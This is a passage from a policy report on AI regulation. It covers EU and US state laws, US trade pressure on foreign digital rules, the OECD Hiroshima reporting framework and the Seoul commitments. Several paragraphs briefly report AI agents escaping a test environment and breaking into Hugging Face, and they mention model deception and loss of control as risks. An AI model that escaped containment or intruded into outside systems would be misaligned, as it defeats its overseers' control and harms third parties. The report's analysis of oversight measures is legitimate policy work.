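| Revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million a year |
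| Models that a developer never releases | Disputed | Covered |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes, loss of control |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York; accounts differ for Illinois |
| Regulator's access to the model | Yes | None under these laws |
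| Power to take a model off the market | Yes, within the EU | None under these laws |

The Code's deadlines are two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. New York's deadline is therefore shorter for a death. For Illinois, CSIS gives a typical deadline of 15 days, while the Illinois Senate Republicans' summary of the enacted law gives 72 hours. The EU's advantage is the range of events that must be reported.

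Suppose a commercially available model shuts down a regional power grid for a day, causing $200 million in damage but no injuries. The state laws would probably not require a report, because the damage is below $1 billion and nobody was hurt, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a dangerous way. The Code would require the developer to tell the AI Office within two days.

Because the EU's rules cover more risks, the same small staff must watch for manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which are harder to measure, as well as for weapons and loss of control. A state law that covers only the gravest dangers is easier to administer. But the EU's lower training threshold is a clear gain for safety, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computation.

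### Whether Europe exported its rules

CSIS argues that the EU and state rules are similar because they evolved together between late 2023 and 2025, although the similarities look like the Brussels effect. In its account, the first influential document was Biden's order of October 2023, whose threshold guided both EU negotiators and state legislators. The same people then worked on several texts. Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and went on to help write the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report behind SB 53. The same companies and campaign groups lobbied on both sides of the Atlantic.

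The thresholds and the timing support this explanation. If California had copied Brussels, its law would probably use the EU's 10^25 operations, but it uses Biden's 10^26. The final Code and Wiener's expanded version of SB 53 both appeared in July 2025, too close together for either to have copied the other's finished text, although drafts of the Code had been public since late 2024.

The evidence from shared advisers is weaker, because it shows that ideas could travel between Brussels and Sacramento but not which way they went. CSIS also had a reason to play down European influence, since it wanted to persuade Washington that the state laws were not foreign imports. But Laura Caroli, who wrote the study with Aalok Mehta, now advises a political group in the European Parliament and had good reason to credit Europe. I find her account more convincing than the claim that Europe simply exported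 its rules, at least for the text of the laws.

It is unclear whether the Act changes what companies do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before the EU's duties began, so their existence is not evidence of European influence. Better evidence would be a change that a developer made for the AI Office and then applied everywhere, such as stricter isolation of its test environments. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to such a change, but its files are confidential, so outsiders may not learn why a company changed its practices.

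If CSIS is right, the laws do not depend on one another. The California and EU rules stayed in force after Trump revoked the executive order that supplied the common threshold. Their common origin also gives them a common weakness, which is that both rely heavily on safety frameworks that the developers write themselves.

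## Trade pressure on foreign AI rules

The US government cannot repeal the EU AI Act, but it can press the EU to weaken it. It can tax European exports, refuse visas to European officials or withhold technology that Europe needs, and offer to stop if the EU changes course. European legislators might then amend the law, or regulators might leave it unenforced. A government that is still drafting a bill might shelve it. Outsiders can easily miss non-enforcement because, unlike an amendment, a case that a regulator never opens leaves no public record.

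Trump set out the policy in a memorandum of 21 February 2025, the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025). He promised tariffs whenever a foreign government burdens US companies with a fine, tax or rule that is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds" abroad. He told officials to consider any regulation that could inhibit a US company's growth or make it jeopardize its intellectual property. He also ordered reviews of digital services taxes, which fall on the revenue of large online companies, in Canada, the UK and five other countries.

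The memorandum does not mention AI and imposed no tariff by itself. The AI Act would fit its criteria well, though, because the Commission can fine developers and request their models' weights and source code.

| Tool | Legal basis | Use or threat over digital rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency tariffs | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Available when Trump threatened Canada in June 2025; ruled out by the Supreme Court in February 2026 |
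| National security tariffs | Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, 1962 | Offer to ease steel and aluminium duties, November 2025 |
| Trade investigations | Section 301 of the Trade Act, 1974 | Brazil, July 2025; EU, announced July 2026 |
| Visa bans | Section 212(a)(3)(C) of the Immigration and Nationality Act | Five Europeans, December 2025 |
| Export limits | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Threat to withhold chips, August 2025 |
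| Trade-deal terms | Agreements between governments | EU–US joint statement, August 2025 |

### Which tariffs the courts left standing

Emergency tariffs were the quickest threat because Trump could impose one within days of announcing it. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the 1977 emergency powers law does not authorise tariffs. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Congress would have granted such a power expressly, as it had in other tariff laws.

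Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows a surcharge for up to 150 days. The law firm Paul, Weiss noted that no president had used it before. In May the Court of International Trade ruled 2–1 that this surcharge also exceeded his authority (Almazora 2026, *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*).

According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect Section 301 or Section 232, which covers imports that threaten national security. Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) reported that steel and aluminium duties on EU goods had reached 50 percent by the start of December 2026. These duties are legally unrelated to digital rules, but a president can offer to lower them in return for a concession. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made such an offer in Brussels on 24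 November 2025, when he told EU ministers that relief for steel and aluminium depended on changes to their digital rules.

Section 301 is the closest fit for a dispute over regulation. The US Trade Representative must find that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens US commerce. He must also seek consultations with the other government. In a 2026 case against Germany, his office also invited written comments and scheduled a hearing. The process can take months, and the office investigated excess factory capacity for eight months before it proposed duties on the EU and 13 other economies on 25 November 2026. *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU* (Stan, 2026) reports that the duties might not begin until January.

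US trade penalties can go beyond tariffs. In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office pointed out that US law also allows "fees or restrictions on foreign services" and listed European companies that had enjoyed open access to the American market, including Mistral AI, as Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported. A penalty on Mistral would hit the company the EU can best cite to show that the AI Act also binds European companies.

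### Investigations of digital rules

The Trade Representative opened a Section 301 case against Brazil on 15 July 2025 that covered digital trade and electronic payments, among other complaints. Measures followed, and by November 2026 the agency was inviting comments on changes to them (USTR, 2026).

Trump has so far been more cautious with the EU. In September 2025 he threatened an investigation after the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In April 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed he was discussing the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, with the Commission. ITIF, a US think tank that has argued for retaliation, quotes him as saying that such talks were happening "really for the first time ever".

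The talks did not prevent another fine. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump for trade investigations. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act by favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the EU–US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU the next day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

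He promised to start immediately. But on 27 November a Politico report, summarised in Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026), still listed an investigation into "digital discrimination" among those to come. The case had probably not formally begun after four months.

A tariff can easily cost more than a fine. The EU exported roughly €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of duty on all of them would cost about €5 billion a year if trade did not change, six times the Google fine. A dispute about search results would then hurt carmakers and winegrowers. Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026), considers this the most damaging feature of Section 301, because it extends the dispute to trade and draws in industries that had no part in it.

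But US businesses and households bore about 90 percent of the cost of the 2025 tariffs, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate cited by Almazora. Trump has also promised to limit new duties on the EU. Gaveas (2026), in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, reports that the Commission responded to the November proposal by insisting on the 15 percent ceiling in the trade deal, and that the European Parliament had obtained safeguard clauses in case Washington broke its commitments. American exporters could therefore lose the access that the deal gave them if Washington set tariffs high enough to punish the EU for its digital rules.

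### Visa bans and chips

On 28 May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a visa policy against foreigners who "censor Americans" (*Announcement of a Visa Restriction Policy Targeting Foreign Nationals Who Censor Americans*, 2025). He applied it to five people on 23 December. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the policy rests on a provision that excludes anyone whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences".

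The best known of the five was Thierry Breton, a former EU internal market commissioner. *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules* (Bahgat, 2025) describes the others as campaigners against disinformation and online hate. Breton had also steered the AI Act through its early negotiations, but Rubio's stated reasons concerned social media. *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that France and Germany protested at once. Visa bans cannot change a law, but they could make a career in enforcement less attractive, particularly for an AI specialist at the Commission who has family in the United States or hopes to work there later.

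Limits on chip exports would put stronger pressure on foreign governments. On 25 August 2025, Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept digital taxes or digital market rules. Europe's data centres depend on US processors, and the June 2026 export control directive on two Anthropic models showed that the same powers also cover models. Nobody has yet used these powers against a foreign AI rule. Withholding chips would cost American companies sales. If a developer could not sell a model in Europe, the Commission would lose its best claim to regulate that model, but the developer would lose its European customers.

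### What the EU promised in the trade deal

The EU and the United States published the terms of their deal four days before Trump's threat over chips. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), both sides agreed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", without defining them. The EU specifically promised not to charge platforms for using telecoms networks or put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement mentions neither the AI Act nor the Digital Markets Act.

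That omission is informative because the EU did name other laws. It promised to address American concerns about its deforestation rules and carbon border charge, and to propose changes to its law on companies' responsibility for harm in their supply chains. Even there, the framework is weak evidence of American influence, since the Commission had proposed loosening the supply-chain law six months earlier, in February 2025. The framework is also not legally binding (German Marshall Fund, 2025).

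The EU accepted a dependence on American AI chips that Washington could later use as leverage. It said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of them and to adopt security requirements in line with those of the United States. In return, the United States committed only to "endeavour to facilitate" the exports.

A binding treaty could restrict AI rules more directly. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code as a condition of selling software, although regulators may still ask for it in a specific investigation. The 2025 statement has no such clause, but a similar one in a treaty between the EU and the United States could let developers contest routine inspections of their models.

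The deal did not end the pressure either. On 25 June 2026, the Council of the EU adopted the regulations that carry out its tariff promises (EUbusiness, *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). A day after the EU ratified the deal, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on any country with a digital services tax (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

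### Why the EU postponed part of the AI Act

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, is the only amendment that has delayed parts of the AI Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or control medical devices. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. The amendment delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not delay the duties of general-purpose model providers, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule.

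In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive AI regulation. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the part of the EU's AI rules that matters most to American developers. The Commission published the Code anyway, and the duties for those models took effect on schedule.

European companies asked for more than they received. On 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission refused the next day. Germany and France later made a narrower request, asking for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, one day before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Drafts had already been circulating for weeks, so the summit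 does not explain the proposal's origin, though it shows that the proposal had powerful supporters.

The most concrete problem was the delay in technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, much as a developer can rely on the Code. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline by a wide margin. Without standards, a manufacturer of medical devices would have had to guess how much testing was enough. Many EU countries had also failed to name the authorities that would supervise the high-risk rules.

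If American pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have softened or postponed the duties on general-purpose models. If the companies had won, it would have postponed both those duties and the high-risk rules. Late standards affected only the high-risk rules, which were the ones legislators postponed. The Commission's first proposal tied the new start date to the readiness of the standards, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the member states later replaced this with fixed dates.

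The most explicit American demand, Lutnick's offer on steel, came five days after the proposal, which also suggests that American pressure did not cause the delay. Washington may still have had some effect. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Commission had discussed changes to the Act with the Trump administration, and American companies that sell hiring software also gained from the delay. The constant threat of tariffs may have made the Commission more willing to listen to European companies. But the delay to the high-risk rules would probably have happened without American pressure.

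Through the Omnibus, the EU postponed a major set of the Act's duties days before they were to start, largely for its own reasons. Anyone relying on the Act as a hedge therefore faces a risk beyond trade pressure.

### Canada and Britain

Canada offers much stronger evidence of American influence. Its digital services tax took 3 percent of the revenue that large online companies earned from Canadian users. The first payments, due on 30 June 2025, covered revenue back to 2022 and would cost US companies about $2 billion. Canada had kept the tax through years of American objections, including a formal complaint from the Biden administration in 2024. Trump had listed the tax in his February memorandum.

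On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax and said he would set a new tariff on Canada within seven days. Canada's government withdrew the tax two days later, hours before the first payment was due, citing the trade negotiations. The explicit US demand and tariff threat, the quick reversal and Canada's stated reason make another cause unlikely.

Canada gained little from the concession. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 percent that August, and in the summer of 2026 he imposed a 50 percent tariff on about $20 billion of them, according to Almazora. The case also concerned a tax, which is easier to trade away than a safety rule because its value is a sum of money. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed when Parliament closed its session on 6 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office.

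In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers expected to publish a bill that autumn but did not. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that the government was delaying the bill to stay close to the Trump administration. Britain had just joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. By June ministers were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would come in 2026 at the earliest.

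This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on anonymous accounts and timing. The first delay came before Trump took office. Ministers also had domestic reasons to wait, because they wanted AI investment and were losing votes in the House of Lords over the use of copyrighted work to train models. Britain kept its 2 percent digital services tax through its May 2025 trade deal, although Trump's memorandum had named that tax and not the AI bill. If American pressure had determined British policy, Britain would likely have dropped the tax first. Fear of American displeasure probably contributed to the bill's delay without being enough to cause it on its own.

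### What makes a foreign rule resistant

The three cases suggest that existing law is much harder to undo than a plan. Britain could shelve its bill without holding a vote or defending the decision in Parliament. Amending the AI Act requires a Commission proposal, a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states. Even the Omnibus, which had broad support, took eight months. Canada's tax was already law, but the government could stop collecting it by announcement and ask Parliament to repeal it later.

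Exposure to American trade matters too. The United States buys about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports and about a fifth of the EU's exports outside the bloc. Canada also faced its threat while emergency tariffs were still available. When a president must hold a hearing before imposing tariffs, the other side has months to find allies and draw up countermeasures.

Support from the regulated companies also helps a foreign rule withstand trade pressure. In his memorandum, Trump told the Trade Representative to create a channel for American businesses to complain about foreign rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have found it awkward to complain about a Code of Practice they had signed, whereas Google had clear reason to complain about its fines. A rule that applies equally to Mistral is also harder to call discriminatory, although Section 301 lets the Trade Representative act against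 practices he considers merely unreasonable.

Threats lose force when they are repeated or carried out regardless. Diplomats told Politico that many European governments had become less wary of a clash, partly because of the Republican defeat in the November elections, according to Raw Story. "They aren't letting up, so what do we have to lose?" one diplomat said. Not all governments share that confidence, and the same report described divisions over a proposed EU-wide digital levy, which Ireland and Malta opposed.

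Enforcement is the most vulnerable to trade pressure, because the Commission can delay a case without anyone else's approval. In September 2025 it held back its Google decision for several days after its trade commissioner objected, Reuters reported, and then imposed the fine. Google's €890 million fine in July 2026 was about 0.25 percent of its parent company's annual revenue, while the Digital Markets Act allows up to 10 percent. The Commission rarely fines companies close to the maximum, so the small fine does not prove that trade pressure influenced it.

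The AI Act gives the Commission the same discretion over frontier developers. Any formal proceedings it opens against OpenAI or Anthropic could begin just as new American duties on European goods take effect.

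## The Hiroshima reporting framework and other voluntary international commitments

Voluntary schemes give the US government much less to object to than foreign laws, which can draw tariff threats because they cost American companies money or make them hand something over. Several such schemes date from 2023 and 2024, when governments were most worried about AI safety, and they survived the revocation of Biden's AI executive order in some form. The most regular is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). Companies answer a standard set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers.

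### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The Group of Seven (G7) started the Hiroshima AI Process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the EU also takes part. On 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, G7 leaders released a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asks developers to take 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their AI systems, labelling AI-generated content and helping to develop technical standards.

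G7 ministers promised in Trento in March 2024 to find a way to monitor the code and gave the job to the OECD, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a draft that summer and launched the finished framework in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. Seventeen organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, helped design it.

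### How a company files a report

An organization can file a report if it is based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or another jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This excludes Chinese developers. Filers do not have to build frontier models, and the first ones included a South Korean school.

The 2025 questionnaire had 39 questions in seven areas: identifying risks, managing risks and information security, transparency about AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling of AI content, safety research, and the use of AI for wider human benefit. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that answering them takes three to four hours, or about five or six minutes a question.

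The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the remaining steps. The company attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff check that the company is based in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD then publishes the report in full, and the company is supposed to file again within 12 months.

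The only sanction is removal from the OECD's list of participants. The OECD may remove a company that goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate information or acts in a way that contradicts its report. Since nobody checks the answers, removal for inaccuracy or contradiction depends on a journalist, a court or a rival exposing the problem.

### Who filed, who stopped and who never started

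The OECD listed 60 reports at the end of November 2026. Companies and other organisations filed 25 in the first round, between February and December 2025. The OECD published 31 more on 2 October 2026 and four in November. Sixteen of the 25 original filers reported again, and 19 organisations reported for the first time.

The table shows the larger US companies. The page counts come from the annex to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the fullest study of the reports.

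| Company | First report | Pages | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 April 2025 | 10 | 2 October 2026 |
| Google | 18 April 2025 | 28 | 2 October 2026 |
| Microsoft | 15 April 2025 | 60 | 2 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 30 | 2 October 2026 |
| Salesforce | 15 April 2025 | 34 | 2 October 2026 |
| Amazon | 31 October 2025 | 23 | None |
| Meta | None | – | None |
| Nvidia | None | – | None |
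| xAI | None | – | None |

Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new version of the questionnaire, according to OECD (2026). Only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. Neither Amazon nor Mistral had filed, and Amazon's previous report had by then passed the 12-month limit.

Meta's absence is the most notable because Meta helped design the framework. Meta and xAI also stayed wholly or partly outside the EU's Code of Practice. The companies least willing to disclose stay out of voluntary schemes, whereas SB 53 applies to Meta and xAI whether or not they support it.

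### What the reports tell the public

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available in late November 2025, surveyed 110 people who work on AI or AI policy, and interviewed some of the framework's designers and users. They found that most answers in the reports were general and hard to verify. Companies described their red-team programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Most did not distinguish between safeguards already in use and safeguards they were planning. Thirteen organisations reported on the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on its models, so readers could not easily compare the reports.

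The questions were partly at fault, because many asked "Does your organization do X?", which makes it easy to answer with a yes and a link. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and refer readers to documents they already control.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the clearest example of a report that told the public nothing it could not already read. Asked how it defines and classifies AI risks, the company referred readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website, and nearly all its other answers do the same kind of thing. Because Anthropic can edit its website at any time, the report also does not preserve what the company was saying in April 2025.

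OpenAI answered the same question more fully. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) first refers to the Preparedness Framework, the company's published safety framework. It then describes a company-wide system that rates each risk by its likelihood and its possible impact on users, the public and OpenAI itself. The system classifies each risk as acceptable, in need of mitigation or unacceptable. It covers both dangers to the public and legal and reputational dangers to the company, but OpenAI does not explain in its answer how it weighs one against the other.

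Another of OpenAI's answers shows how little an unchecked statement can guarantee. The company wrote in April 2025 that it tested unreleased models in secure environments with restricted access, audit logs and monitoring. Fifteen months later it disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. The answer was too general for the escape to prove it false, since it covered how OpenAI controlled people's access but included almost nothing about how it would contain a model.

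The people who wrote the reports were more positive. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 filers, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Some had mainly rearranged already public information, while others had to collect new information from colleagues. Many said the exercise had improved coordination between departments. This may well be true, but the interviewees were responsible for the reports and had reasons to think the work worthwhile.

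Ema and colleagues also showed a sample ranking of reports to a meeting of companies, officials and academics in June 2025, and some participants objected strongly. OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* also opposes ranking because it could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. This worry is reasonable because a company that admitted a weakness might score below one that hid it. But without comparison, a company gets much the same credit for ten pages of links as for 60 pages of explanation.

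### The 2026 version

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026. It replaced many open questions with checkboxes and marks which questions suit model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. This should make the reports easier to compare and less work for small firms.

Some of the new questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* are more specific. Companies must describe how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable. They can tick boxes to show whether they isolate test environments from outside networks, limit outgoing internet access and disable dangerous abilities during tests. Companies that use AI agents must say whether a person can interrupt the agents. These questions cover much of what went wrong in the Hugging Face attack, although the OECD wrote them before the attack became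 public. But a company can leave the boxes on testing blank and describe its approach in general terms under "other".

Other checkboxes are poor evidence of good practice. One list of copyright safeguards includes training that is "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data". AI companies make this argument in court to defend their use of copyrighted work, and ticking the box does nothing to protect authors.

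The OECD still does not check the answers, and it warns that a report is not evidence of compliance with any other framework. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that companies say which parts of a report an outsider had audited, who did the audit and what the results were. Version 2.0 lets companies say that they use independent testers but does not require them to publish the results.

### Why the framework survived the change of president

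The OECD opened the framework to companies about three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The timing was awkward for the new administration, because the G7 had commissioned the framework under Biden and Vance warned against regulation at the Paris summit that month.

The administration's view of the Hiroshima process has to be inferred from its wider policy. CSIS describes that policy as consistently deregulatory, which would suggest little enthusiasm for an international code. But Trump objects to foreign rules because they fine American companies, tax them or force them to give up intellectual property. The Hiroshima framework does none of this, and companies decide for themselves what to include in their reports.

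The administration also had nothing convenient to cancel. The G7 had already given the OECD its instructions. American companies file directly with the OECD, so they need no federal agency to collect the reports, act of Congress or presidential signature. The framework has no dedicated federal grant for the White House to withhold. The companies' reasons for filing did not depend on Washington either. The people Ema and colleagues interviewed wanted to impress foreign governments, reassure business customers and prepare for regulation in other countries, and these reasons mattered as much in April 2025 as a year earlier.

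The framework is partly exposed to changes in US policy. The OECD makes decisions by consensus, so a hostile administration could block new work. It could also withhold US dues, which are the largest contribution to the OECD's budget.

The framework has also relied on supportive G7 presidencies. Japan started the process in 2023, Italy pushed for the reporting system in 2024, and France hosted the launch of version 2.0 in 2026. French support visibly increased filings by French organisations, from none in the first round to ten in the second. By the usual rotation, the United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. The administration could then leave the framework off the agenda and let companies lose interest, without having to abolish anything.

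### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 AI companies made a more demanding set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Four more companies joined later. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company promised to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. If it could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would not develop or release the model. The companies were to publish their thresholds before the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

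On paper, this commitment was stronger than Biden's order, which did not require companies to withhold dangerous models. Three Chinese developers eventually signed it, so it also reached beyond the countries covered by the Hiroshima framework. But each company set its own thresholds, and no government or independent body was responsible for checking whether companies respected them.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks which signatories have published frameworks. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 frameworks from the 20 signatories in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

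| Outcome by December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

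The leading US developers all kept the promise to publish frameworks, including Meta and xAI, which have never filed a Hiroshima report. None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) had done so. The total of 12 out of 20 therefore understates the promise's value as a hedge against a reversal in Washington, because most of the missing frameworks belong to companies outside the United States.

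Outsiders can count the published documents, but they cannot tell whether a company has quietly released a model above its own threshold, because the company runs the tests and interprets the results. Compliance can be disputed even when the text is public. In the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and The Midas Project read the same framework in opposite ways.

### The institutes drop "safety" from their name

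Governments also tried to cooperate on testing. On 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US met in San Francisco to form a network. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said its members aimed to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

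The network's two best-known members soon changed their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became CAISI. The network also changed its name after a meeting in San Diego. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

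The new name reflects a narrower purpose. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's task as strengthening the science behind testing, so that countries have a shared way to understand AI systems and the confidence to adopt them. The earlier aim of minimising harm is much less prominent.

The network may have survived because of this change. An administration that had removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name would have found it awkward to stay in a network that kept the word, but it had no reason to object to measurement. The technical work matters for safety whatever it is called. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the network met again in Seoul and published a document on good practice in evaluation. The EU's AI Office can now order tests of American models,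 and it will do so better if governments have already agreed on how to run and interpret them.

The network has no authority over developers, though. It can help a government improve its methods for testing models, but it cannot take over the testing if that government stops.

### The summits turn to investment

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series that Britain began with the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. CSIS finds that the subject changed along with the titles, from safety to national sovereignty, investment and AI adoption. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote €109 billion in private investment in French AI.

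The companies' promises changed too. In Seoul they had agreed to set limits on dangerous abilities. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments include publishing anonymised statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages and cultural settings. Both are worthwhile, and the testing could also improve safety, since a model that refuses to help with a weapon in English may not refuse in a language its developer never tested. But the New Delhi promises did not strengthen the Seoul ones or create a way to check whether companies were keeping them.

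The Trump administration was only partly responsible for this. France and India both wanted AI industries of their own, and as hosts they chose the agenda. Britain, which had started the summit series, joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Summits are a weak way to maintain safety requirements because each new host can change the agenda, and companies have no legal duty to report back on their earlier promises.

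The Hiroshima questionnaire has kept a little of what the summits dropped. In version 2.0, the OECD cites the Seoul commitments in its question about thresholds for severe risk, which it asks every year. Version 2.0 also includes the New Delhi subjects, so companies now answer questions from both summits on the same form.

### Whether voluntary reports lead to laws

Supporters argue that voluntary reporting prepares companies for binding rules. Amanda Craig of Microsoft, quoted by OECD (2025), said the framework could "help align organisations on emerging reporting expectations". On this view, a company that has already assigned staff to reporting and agreed on its terms has less reason to oppose a law requiring the same.

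Safety frameworks fit this account well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first voluntary ones to September 2023. The Seoul commitments then spread the practice to companies that had not yet published any. Sixteen months after Seoul, Newsom signed SB 53, which made such frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. New York, Illinois and the EU's Code of Practice also use them. Lawmakers could point to working examples, and companies could hardly say that writing a framework was impossible.

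In the same history, companies' existing voluntary practice helped to get a law passed but probably also limited what the law contained. CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 1047's limit on releases went well beyond industry practice, while SB 53 mostly made that practice a legal requirement.

There is much less evidence that the Hiroshima reports have influenced any law. The influence seems to run mainly from law to the reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies' first reports emphasised EU legislation as a guide to how they govern AI. Japan may be the most likely place for the reports to gain legal weight, since it started the process and passed its own AI law in May 2025. Some of Ema and colleagues' interviewees hoped that one report could eventually satisfy several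 countries' rules.

The critics are therefore mostly right about the largest American developers, which already publish safety frameworks and a system card with each major model. Their Hiroshima reports have so far just summarized or linked to these documents. Reports from smaller companies are probably more useful, because those companies publish less elsewhere.

A voluntary report can still have legal consequences, because the company makes public statements and attests that they are accurate. California's attorney general could act against a false answer in a Hiroshima report under SB 53 or the older law behind the OpenAI lawsuit, without help from the OECD or the federal government. Companies' lawyers presumably know this, which gives them another reason to keep the answers vague.

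## The Council of Europe AI convention and the US signature without ratification

A company can stop filing a voluntary report, such as the Hiroshima one, at any time. A treaty binds a state under international law even after its government changes, so in principle it is a stronger hedge. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the first legally binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States signed it that day, but neither Biden nor Trump has ratified it.

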